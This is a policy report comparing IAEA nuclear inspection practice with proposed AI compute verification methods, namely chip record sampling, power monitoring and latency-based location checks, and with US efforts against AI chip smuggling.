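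Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, argued that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect. He was right that the attacks interrupted inspections that Iran had allowed to continue after 2021. Iran also has reason to worry about where its information goes. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and an exact account of where the uranium is would help anyone planning another strike.

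The attacks do not fully explain why the sites remain closed. The United States, Britain, France and Germany said in November, citing Grossi, that there was no technical reason for keeping inspectors out. The IAEA holds that Iran cannot legally make its cooperation conditional on an end to threats. The agency had offered to take Iran's security concerns into account and tried to do so in the Cairo agreement.

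### Libya loses the broader conclusion

Even without a dispute like Iran's, the IAEA can lose the information that justified fewer visits to a State. Libya had been under integrated safeguards, but the IAEA could not renew its broader conclusion for 2019. Libya had declared nuclear material at one location under its Additional Protocol, and the IAEA had long been unable to verify Libya's reports on the material's status. The IAEA found no sign that Libya had diverted declared material, so it still drew the narrower conclusion.

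This did not lead to more visits that year. The IAEA made no inspections, design checks or complementary access visits in Libya in 2019, and kept integrated safeguards partly in place. Libya was in a civil war at the time. There appears to be no public count showing whether visits increased later.

Ukraine also had declared material that inspectors could not check in 2019. They missed a planned visit to a research reactor in Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, but the IAEA still drew the broader conclusion for Ukraine after considering all its information about the country and finding no proliferation concern. A State evidently does not automatically lose the conclusion because of one unverified location, so the IAEA has to judge how large a gap it can accept. A State could therefore remain under integrated safeguards for some time after the IAEA's information about it has begun to deteriorate.

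### How quickly visits can return

The IAEA can increase inspections almost immediately if its inspectors already have access. When Iran changed its set-up for producing highly enriched uranium at Fordow without first informing the IAEA, the agency increased the "frequency and intensity" of its checks there, according to the research organisation Crisis Group.

Inspectors take longer to return after a complete stop. After the 2025 attacks, they needed about two months to get back to Bushehr and nearly eight months to cover the other undamaged facilities. They made ten visits in October and November, or five a month, compared with about 46 inspections and design checks a month in 2019. Much of the drop came from the closure of the enrichment plants, where inspectors had made more than half of their 2019 inspections.

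Even a willing State may not be ready for a sudden increase in inspections. Inspectors need the State's approval, and many need visas. In 2019 about a fifth of States restricted or delayed approval of inspectors, and about a tenth caused problems with visas. The IAEA reported that this sometimes limited its ability to respond when its inspection needs changed. Customs difficulties also affected 14 per cent of its equipment shipments outside the European Union.

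The IAEA would also need enough staff to return to the old schedule. In the earlier example of ten power reactors, going from 12 visits a year back to 40 would add 28, which the IAEA could probably manage in one State. Doing this in many States at once would be much harder. States under integrated safeguards took 4,115 person-days of inspection in 2019, out of about 6,700 worldwide. Doubling the effort in all of them would raise the worldwide total by more than 60 per cent.

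The IAEA can prepare for some of this in advance. Inspectors have not worked in North Korea since April 2009, but in 2019 the IAEA was still buying equipment, training staff and updating its procedures so that it could return promptly after a political agreement. It has also collected satellite images more often. These preparations shorten the delay once a State agrees to admit inspectors, but they do not help the IAEA obtain that agreement.

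Later visits also cannot recover everything that inspectors missed. They can count the uranium again if Iran makes it available and compare the result with the verified stock of June 2025, but they have no equally good baseline for the centrifuges. The uranium record was recent because the IAEA had kept visiting often, and resuming frequent visits later cannot make an old record more recent. If access ends in a State where the IAEA checks spent fuel once a year, its last full count could be almost a year old, compared with at most three months under the old quarterly schedule.

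## Hardware records and chip sampling in AI data centres

The IAEA cannot reconstruct Iran's centrifuge production because Iran withheld the camera recordings and later removed the cameras. To avoid such gaps, researchers who study how to verify agreements on AI propose that AI chips, or devices attached to them, record the chips' work, and that inspectors check a random sample of the chips. Researchers have tested some of the sensors, but there appears to be no public test of a complete system.

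Good records could replace some visits to declared data centres, as cameras and mailbox declarations do at nuclear plants, but records cannot cover chips that an operator has hidden.

### Shavit's scheme

Developers train a large AI model by running thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. During training, the chips repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A government might want to ban training runs above a certain size or require approval for them. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for inspectors to find prohibited runs afterwards:

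1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) copies the part of the model's weights that is in its memory. The operator stores the copy. The chip keeps a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the copy.
2. The operator also keeps a transcript of each run, with the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Governments track chips from the factory onwards and keep a directory of their owners.
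4. Inspectors pick chips at random from the directory. They check the serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.
5. For each hash, the operator has to produce a matching transcript. Repeating short segments of the training shows whether the transcript really leads to the recorded weights.

Both sides would repeat the segments on a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that they both trust and that has no outside connection. The inspectors would learn only whether the run passed, so the operator would not have to hand over its data or its model.

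Chips could also send their hashes to inspectors over a network. Shavit thought this might deter most operators, but not a government with skilled hackers and unlimited physical access to the chips. Most hardware attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide from a later inspection, so the scheme still needs people to examine chips. Operators that do not want inspectors in their data centres could ship the selected chips to a neutral site.

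Shavit left two large problems open. There was no proven method for detecting a forged transcript, and no simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until someone solves the second problem, operators would have to exempt some chips, and inspectors' findings would apply only to the rest.

### What the devices record

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, compared the main options. They started from a framework used by the IAEA and divided verification into four tasks, which are to confirm that:

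- the operator did the work it declared;
- this work followed the rules;
- the declared data centres did no other large-scale work;
- nobody has a large undeclared cluster of chips.

A State that wants to cheat will choose the task at which inspectors are weakest, so excellent records for the first three are of little use if the fourth is neglected. Hardware telemetry mostly helps with those three:

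| Kind of record | What it shows | What each side has to trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload records from the chip | the models, data and code it ran | inspectors: the chip's design, manufacture and firmware; operator: the protection of its secrets | some security features exist, but not a log that could withstand a hostile government |
| Network traffic | data passing between chips, or in and out of the data centre | inspectors: that no traffic bypasses the device; operator: that the device leaks nothing | detailed designs |
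| Power use | how hard the chips work, and often whether they are training | inspectors: the sensor and its position; operator: that it has no hidden functions | tests on single chips, simulations of data centres |
| Chip identity | which chip is present and who owns it | inspectors: the serial number and the directory of owners | serial numbers exist, but not a complete international directory |

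Workload records are the most detailed, but to use them inspectors have to rely on a chip that the operator controls and that a rival country may have designed. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD security features. Manufacturers often cannot repair such flaws in chips they have already sold. Replacing four million NVIDIA H100 chips, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

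NVIDIA's chips already report figures such as temperature, memory use and power draw. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of these figures once a second, without measurably slowing the chip or seeing the operator's code, weights or data. Their method identified training with 98 per cent accuracy across nine types of chip, but detection fell to 43 per cent against the most effective disguise. Inspectors would also have to trust that the chip reports the figures accurately.

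A network tap is a separate device, so the two sides can examine its design together. To record everything that chips send one another, manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware around the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the tap where data enters and leaves the data centre. The device hashes the traffic, the operator stores the data, and inspectors later choose hashes at random and have the matching data checked in a secure facility. Optical splitters let the operator see exactly what the inspectors receive, so neither side has to trust a processor built by the other.

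This design would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building unnoticed, but it would not prevent the training run itself. It works only if someone also guards the building against other connections. Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification and expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

A label alone proves little about a chip's identity, even though identity seems the simplest thing to check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment alleging that smugglers prepared non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers for an inspection. It recommends that inspectors test whether the equipment works and examine the labels for tampering. Remote location checks can add evidence of where a chip is, but not of what it has been computing.

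In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms and considered cloud companies' billing records and coarse power metering ready for use. Secure meters inside the chip still need research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years before enough chips have them.

### Tests of power monitoring in 2026

Power sensors are the most promising devices for replacing visits, because inspectors can place them outside the chip and read them continuously. They can detect training because the chips compute together, exchange their results and start again, often about once a second, and their power use rises and falls with each cycle.

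Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current drawn by one NVIDIA H200 chip (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). Their method separated training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for model families that were new to it. One kind of disguise reduced detection to between 48 and 88 per cent, but an additional test raised it to at least 98 per cent.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that needs no examples of cheating. It learns what the declared work looks like and flags anything else. In a test on one H200 GPU, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

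One alarm is too few to estimate a rate precisely. But if the same rate held in a data centre with 100,000 chips, inspectors would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour:

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,400

Inspectors could not investigate every alarm, let alone visit the data centre for each one. A large training run would set off alarms on thousands of chips at once, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, though they would then miss small runs. Kimpson's test did not cover this approach, and it used a model far smaller than frontier models.

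Inspectors also need access before the method can save any visits, because they have to record the declared work on the operator's own chips. If they leave out one kind of work, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the chips do it, which reveals the mistake. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may later treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors can test the monitor by running some known training, but this does not expose every corrupted recording. The IAEA's cameras likewise depend on a correct first measurement.

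*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies a single meter for a whole data centre, because a meter on each chip would be expensive. In simulations, the meter detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 per cent of the periods without a run. Since a day has 288 five-minute periods, this would mean about three false alarms a day at each site. Combining a full day of data cut false alarms to 0.1 per cent per run while still catching at least 87 per cent of runs that used the strongest disguise the study found. In small-scale training, that disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more computation for the same result.

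These results are encouraging, but they come from simulated data. The meter also detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with the same rhythm could trigger it.

If a rule limits the amount of computation, inspectors also need to know how much an operator could have hidden. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper bound on this amount from power measurements. The bound is useful only if it is tight, because a small percentage of a very large data centre's capacity may be enough for a prohibited run.

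### How many chips inspectors need to check

Suppose that a share *f* of the declared chips took part in a prohibited run and that inspectors choose *n* chips at random. If every chip involved still has a readable record of the run, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 5 per cent of the chips took part, 59 random chips give a 95 per cent chance of finding one with a record of the run. If only 0.5 per cent took part, inspectors need 598. The number depends on the run's share of all the chips, so the same run of 5,000 chips is much harder to find in a larger stock:

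| Declared chips | Share in the run | Chips to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5% | 59 |
| 1 million | 0.5% | 598 |
| 10 million | 0.05% | 5,990 |

Several companies could also each contribute a few chips to a joint run, using only a small share of each company's stock. To address this, Shavit proposed treating all the world's chips as one stock, which requires many more checks.

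The formula assumes that each chip recorded the run, but under Shavit's scheme a chip might save a copy of the weights only once every ten days on average. A chip that worked on the run for a short time may have saved nothing. If 5 per cent of the chips took part, the numbers change as follows:

| Days each chip spent on the run | Chance that it recorded the run | Chips to check for a 95% chance |
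|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 629 |
| 7 | 50% | 118 |
| 30 | 95% | 62 |

More frequent copies would help, but each one briefly interrupts the chip and may hold up the others working with it.

Shavit used a fuller version of this calculation to estimate how many inspectors the world would need. Shavit assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a run that exceeded the permitted amount by 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The excess would keep about 1,300 such chips busy for 30 days. Inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of finding the run within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors; the IAEA had 280 in 2021. Finding a run ten times as large would take about a tenth as many checks.

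At an estimated 1,000 chips a year, one inspector would need about 13 working days to check 59 chips and more than half a year to check 598. That rate was a guess, since no inspectorate had tried such checks.

Remote reporting would not reduce the number of chips that inspectors have to examine, though it might let them examine chips less often. If the chips sent in their hashes, inspectors could read all of them without travelling. An operator that wanted to hide a run would then have to disable or falsify the reports of every chip involved. Inspectors looking for signs of tampering would be searching for the same share of chips as before, so they would still have to examine 59. They could do this less often if the signs of tampering stayed visible for longer than the chips kept their logs, and if the operator could not replace the affected chips in the meantime.

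### How long the records last

Inspectors can find a training run only if its records still exist when they look, so the longest useful gap between visits is the time that chips keep their records. If chips keep records for 90 days and inspectors come once a year, an operator could train a model in the first 275 days after a visit and leave no records for them to find, however many chips they checked.

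Keeping records for a full year closes this gap, but inspectors who visit yearly may still find a run months after it ends. A 60-day run started the day after a visit would end about ten months before the next one. Random visits would make such planning riskier, as they do at Japan's fuel plants. But to find every run within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to sample chips about once a month or receive reliable data between visits.

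The hashes take up little space and could stay on the chip or go to a server that the inspectors trust. Storing the data behind them is more expensive. A single saved version of a large model may take up terabytes, and under Shavit's scheme the operator has to keep many versions until inspectors have checked the run. Cankaya and colleagues would require operators to store all the hashed traffic for the period set by the agreement. An operator that deleted the data early would leave hashes it could not explain. Inspectors could treat this as a violation, but they might never learn what the chips had been doing.

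Shavit points out that once a model is trained, people could copy its weights without detection and run it on ordinary consumer hardware. Inspectors who found the training run ten months later could still prove a violation and help deter the next one, but they could not reliably recover every copy.

Power monitoring could shorten the delay, since it can give a warning within seconds or days. It reveals much less about the model than the chips' records do, so inspectors would still need those records to find out whether the run broke a rule. A sensible arrangement would use the power data to decide when to visit, and keep some random visits to check that nobody has interfered with the sensors.

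### Where the nuclear comparison is weak

Several proposals take the IAEA as their example. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ramiah et al., 2025) calls its combination of inspections, cameras, sampling and satellite images a "vital role model" that makes violations detectable in practice. This overstates the IAEA's record, because the agency missed Iraq's programme before 1991 and, as Baker and colleagues note, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

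Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, comes closest to proposing that AI inspectors trade visits for information. Inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks to check whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring. Ansari similarly argues that inspectors would need to be able to detect tampering with the hardware, as they can with an IAEA seal, but that the hardware would not have to be tamper-proof.

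When the IAEA reduced its visits, it had several advantages that an AI inspectorate would lack, including an agreed quantity to look for, such as eight kilograms of plutonium. The nearest equivalent for AI is a limit on computation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations pose a systemic risk. A fixed limit soon becomes outdated, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same abilities with less computation, while the world's stock of chips grows. Suppose a dangerous run uses 5 per cent of all chips today, and each year the computation it needs halves and the stock of chips doubles. The run's share then falls by a factor of four each year, and the number of chips to check rises from 59 to 239 after one year and 958 after two.

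Baker and colleagues conclude that it is probably impossible to permanently prevent a given AI ability from spreading. In their view, verification would mainly cover the most advanced models and give governments time to prepare defences.

AI also has no settled timeliness goal. The counterpart of the IAEA's conversion time would be the time between a model's training and its harmful use, which might be days or years depending on the model and the harm. Shavit's 30 days is an assumption for the calculation, not an estimate of this period.

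AI data centres also have no baseline of past inspections. The IAEA could compare its reduced schedule with decades of quarterly visits and knew roughly what inspectors would find. Nobody can say how many data centre visits telemetry would replace, or how many real problems inspectors would miss if they visited less often. Shavit suggested that companies let outsiders practise inspecting chips, and Belfield proposed trial audits of data centres. Trials would be more informative if inspectors visited often at first and compared their findings with the remote data.

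A nuclear fuel assembly looks much the same from one year to the next, while an AI company may change its code every week. Kimpson's monitor would probably need a new recording whenever the declared work changed substantially, and each recording requires access to the operator's chips. A company that changes its software often might therefore need more visits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require the operator to switch off its chips if inspectors cannot be sure enough what the chips are doing. Inspectors or other approved methods would then have to continually confirm that the chips stay off.

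Protecting commercial secrets during inspections is a problem in both fields, but it is harder in AI. A nuclear inspector can measure a fuel assembly without learning how the company designed it. In AI, inspectors often need to examine the weights, data and code that companies most want to protect. Trusted clusters might solve this, but they would have to be secure enough to convince rival governments. Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets.

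### Finding chips that nobody declared

Sampling declared chips cannot find a training run on undeclared ones. If an operator declares 95 per cent of its chips and does all its prohibited training on the rest, inspectors could check every declared chip and find no record of the run. As with spent fuel, inspectors need a separate search for anything undeclared.

The best answer for AI is to account for chips from the moment they are made. In 2023 Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories that could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, so monitors could count the output at a small number of places. They could then compare it with the directory of owners:

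chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips destroyed − chips located

This resembles the IAEA's calculation of material unaccounted for, and small errors matter as much here. If the world has ten million chips and inspectors can locate 99 per cent of them, 100,000 are unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues consider a cluster large-scale if it has at least a few thousand chips. Many older chips have no reliable record of ownership, so their owners may be hard to find.

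Guards and cameras at the gates of a declared data centre can help keep chips inside. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that such jointly monitored entrances could be ready in less than two years, because most data centres already have fences and cameras.

Hidden data centres also use a lot of electricity and give off heat. Inspectors could look for these signs in energy records and infrared satellite images, and compare them with sales of cooling and other equipment. Baker and colleagues regard satellite images only as a supplement, since an operator could disguise a site or spread its chips over many smaller ones. A building can also use a lot of power without containing AI chips. These sources are most useful for choosing where to inspect, and inspectors would again need a right to visit.

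Whistleblowers could reveal hidden sites as well as secret work at declared ones. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. As a rough estimate using the sampling formula, if each person who knew of a violation had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the probability of exposure would be 95 per cent for a secret shared by 300 people, but only 18 per cent for one shared by 20 carefully chosen people. The chances are not actually independent, because a government that can frighten one employee into silence can probably frighten the others too. AI is also taking over more of the development work, so fewer people may need to know.

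The IAEA combines many such incomplete sources in its State evaluations. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools the agency uses for this purpose. Krawec takes no side on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". Critics have called the idea unworkable because the technology, the means of enforcement and the role of States are too different, but Krawec argues that these objections are too general to rule out individual tools.

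Krawec discusses three tools in detail:

| IAEA tool | Possible AI equivalent | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources, which collects new material twice a day for analysts to review | a public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | high |
| Voluntary reports by States | fuller reports by AI companies on misuse, outside audits and safety tests | medium |
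| Itemized list of all nuclear material at a facility | confidential list of the chips and other hardware in each data centre | low |

Independent researchers could build the database without anyone's permission, and it might help them notice an undeclared data centre. The hardware list gets a low rating because no international body yet has the power to demand it. Inspectors cannot draw a random sample without a complete list, so even the 59-chip check depends on a body with that power.

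## Remote location checks on exported AI chips

No international body can demand a list of the chips in every data centre, but the United States can set conditions on the chips its companies export. It restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Congress is close to requiring checks on where exported chips end up. One method is to estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a signal over the internet. American officials currently check very few exported goods on site, so this method is more likely to change which sites they visit than to reduce the number of visits.

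### Smuggling and the shortage of inspectors

On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told the Senate Banking Committee he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Huang also said Nvidia had complied with export controls. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he had never acknowledged the smuggling before. Nvidia had good reason not to admit it, so the statement is strong evidence that smuggling happens, but not of how much. The number of diverted chips is among the questions still open in McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

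The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the export rules. The department's inspector general found that officers conduct post-shipment checks on less than 1 per cent of items exported to China and Hong Kong each year (Commerce OIG, 2026). That figure covers all kinds of goods and excludes the Southeast Asian countries through which lawmakers fear chips reach China.

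BIS had 585 funded positions in 2024, up from 403 in 2013, according to GAO. That count includes the staff who process licences, so only some of the bureau's employees could inspect a data centre abroad. BIS (2025) asked for $239 million for its national security work in fiscal year 2026, about twice the 2024 amount. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Export Controls Enforcement Act* (2025), would station more export control officers abroad.

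### How response time limits distance

Advanced AI chips contain a secret key that they can use to prove their identity. A location check uses this key as follows:

1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures the time between sending and receiving.

No signal can travel faster than light, and in optical fibre it covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The delay therefore sets a limit:

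maximum distance = ½ × delay × signal speed

If the response takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that a fast response shows that a chip is near the server, but a slow one does not show that it is far away, because the operator can add delay. Officials can therefore use a fast response to a server near Malaysia to rule out that a chip is in Beijing, but they cannot use a slow response to prove that it is in Beijing.

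The strict limit is often much larger than the chip's actual distance because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that routing and congestion change the relationship between delay and distance. Officials could get a tighter estimate by assuming typical routes, but an operator could then use a fast private line to make a chip appear closer than it is. Suppose ordinary connections take twice the minimum time, so that a delay of 20 milliseconds suggests a distance of 1,000 kilometres. A chip 1,800 kilometres away on a direct fibre could respond in 18 milliseconds and appear to be 900 kilometres away.

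An operator could also forward the challenge to a stand-in near the landmark server. This works if the stand-in can sign as the smuggled chip, for instance with a copy of its key. Avellar and Grunewald add that an attacker who controls a landmark server can falsify the measurements. They recommend registering each chip at a specific place and putting many servers near countries with a high smuggling risk.

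In tests with 167 landmarks, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* located one Nvidia chip to within 44 kilometres and another to within 270 kilometres. The error was larger where landmarks were sparse. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, that the error is about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. Accuracy to within 44 kilometres is not enough to identify a building, but it could show which country a chip in Hanoi was in. Accuracy to within 270 kilometres could not, because Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China.

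The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. But a chip can respond to a check only once someone has installed and connected it, so the check cannot detect a diversion during shipping or storage until the chip fails to respond when expected.

### What a location leaves out

A location check can show where a chip is, but not who is using it. Chinese companies have rented advanced chips in foreign data centres and used them remotely, which a location check would not detect. To learn what a chip is computing, officials would need workload records or other sensors.

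BIS has tried to close this gap with a licensing rule. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A foreign data centre now needs a licence to supply companies headquartered in China with more than a set amount of computing capacity. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply. Officials need customer records to enforce the rule, but a company can hide its Chinese ownership by renting through an intermediary.

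### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. It had not become law by early December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval the sponsors needed to move the package forward. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

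The final wording may still change. A version from June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data centre chips that companies export or transfer abroad. It lists several acceptable kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- periodic statements that all chips are accounted for, from an American company that controls them or another entity the department considers reliable;
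- location checks through a landmark server;
- other methods that show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The department could require sellers and buyers to report chips that fail a check, after allowing a reasonable time for repairs. It could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, similar to the directory of owners in Shavit's scheme.

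The requirement would not apply to chips inside the United States, so a smuggler could buy chips there that might have no location check and secretly ship them abroad. The rule would cover chips already abroad only if their owners transferred or re-exported them.

### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia already offers a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that uses server data and response delays to assess whether chips are at authorized sites, and it covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is only about 2.5 per cent of the four million H100 chips in Baker and colleagues' cost estimate, and Nvidia has sold many other models.

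On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. It gave no start date. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool is free.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed Foster's account, but its decision to require the tool makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

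Another weakness of a system run by Nvidia is that the company earns money from the sales it would be checking. BIS would therefore need to test Nvidia's results for itself, as the IAEA does with cameras it shares with national authorities.

### Sending officers where a check fails

The best argument for location checks is that BIS can use them to decide which few sites to visit. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 foreign sites have American chips, 20 of them have secretly passed chips on, officers can visit 50 sites a year, and a visit always reveals missing chips.

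| How officers choose the 50 sites | Diverting sites that raise an alarm | Honest sites that raise an alarm | Diverting sites found |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | – | – | 1 |
| From alarms, with 5% false alarms | 18 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 13 |
| From alarms, with 20% false alarms | 18 of 20 | 196 of 980 | 4 |
| From alarms, with 5% false alarms and skilled smugglers | 2 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 2 |

Good checks make each visit far more productive, but false alarms can cancel most of that gain. Even in the second row, 67 sites raise an alarm, more than officers can visit.

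Chips often stop responding to location checks for reasons other than smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year, or almost one a week. BIS would need records of repairs and disposals to avoid treating each replaced chip as possibly smuggled.

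Officials can also try cheaper steps before travelling to a site. Avellar and Grunewald suggest running location checks continuously and following up anomalies by video or in person. In a video walkthrough, an auditor tells the site's staff where to point the camera and gives them unexpected tasks, which makes it harder to substitute a fake video. BIS could also ask the owner to send a particular chip to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. If the chip arrives on time, it was probably still in the country.

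Visits and remote checks can make up for each other's weaknesses. In the smuggling case involving alleged replica servers, one defendant also allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection. The inspectors could have asked for a working chip to sign a challenge, which a replica with a copied label cannot do. Inspectors on site can also notice a relay or an unexplained private line that a remote check would miss.

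A visit is less useful once the chips are gone. Officers can confirm that chips are missing from the last known site and question the owner, but the chips may be in China, where American officers cannot search a building without Chinese consent. A full inventory of exported chips would at least show how many were missing, but it would not show how many chips China had made itself.

### Objections from security experts and foreign buyers

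The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law warns that the required mechanisms could make chips easier to attack. It compares the mechanisms to the Clipper chip, an American encryption device that gave the government a way to read private communications. An AT&T researcher revealed a serious flaw in the Clipper chip in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used it.

Supporters reply in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. This overstates the June text, under which the bill may not be construed to *direct* the department to require a mechanism such as a kill switch. The text also leaves the department's other enforcement powers unchanged. The comparison with Clipper is weak too, because a location check needs only a signature, not access to the customer's data. But new firmware can contain mistakes,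 and the bill's detailed study of new vulnerabilities would be due up to a year after the first requirement.

Foreign customers may worry most about what else the software reports. A location check alone reveals a chip's identity and rough position. Fleet Intelligence also uses server data, and ordinary chip readings can reveal whether a chip is training a model. Officials who want to know how chips are used would therefore have to ask customers to disclose more than location. Customers would have more reason to accept the checks if Nvidia published exactly which data leaves the site and let outsiders examine the software.

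Sovereignty is harder to resolve. A State accepts IAEA inspectors through an agreement it has signed, but a foreign company would accept American tracking as a condition of buying chips, and its government might have no say. The June text would require the department to explain how the rules apply in countries with data privacy or data localization laws, and to be flexible where needed. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China's government opposes the whole package of chip bills, which it calls a threat to global supply chains.

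Some buyers might turn to Chinese chips instead. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that the alternative, broad export restrictions, would drive away more buyers. The bill lets the department waive the requirement if it harms American competitiveness and enough foreign chips without such checks are available. This limits the commercial damage, but the checks could lapse just as buyers gain other sources of chips.

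### Whether location checks save visits

The IAEA could cut its visits to a reactor from four a year to one because it was already making regular visits. BIS has no comparable schedule of inspections to reduce. Under the June text, a company might use location checks to avoid on-site audits, but most of those audits do not take place today.

For chips, the reward for better information may also be more exports rather than fewer inspections. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) suggested that better detection could allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to more countries. If exports double and BIS visits the same share of buyers, it will need about twice as many visits. The IAEA's worldwide figures likewise show no fall in inspection days from adding remote data.

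Nvidia may add its own visits. AiSeek's *NVIDIA Expands National Security and Export Control Compliance Plan* (2026) lists on-site checks after shipment in the same November programme as the tracking requirement. Location checks will therefore probably redirect BIS's visits and create some new ones in the first years.

To test this, BIS could publish how many visits it made because of a failed check, how many sites it chose at random, and what it found in each group. It would also need to count alarms that officials resolved without travelling. The results would distinguish the three possible effects:

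| Effect of location checks | Visits per 10,000 exported chips | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| They replace visits | fall | random visits find no more missing chips than before |
| They redirect visits | stay about the same | more visits uncover diversion |
| They create visits | rise | many of the added visits follow up alarms |

The June text would let the department apply different mechanisms in different regions. If the department introduced location checks in some countries first, it could compare those countries with similar ones that still relied on audits.

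This test needs random visits to sites without alarms, because only those visits can reveal smugglers who have fooled the checks. In the last row of the earlier example, 18 of the 949 sites without an alarm have lost chips, and officers would need about 145 random visits for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. At 50 visits a year, that would take almost three years, with no visits left for sites with alarms.
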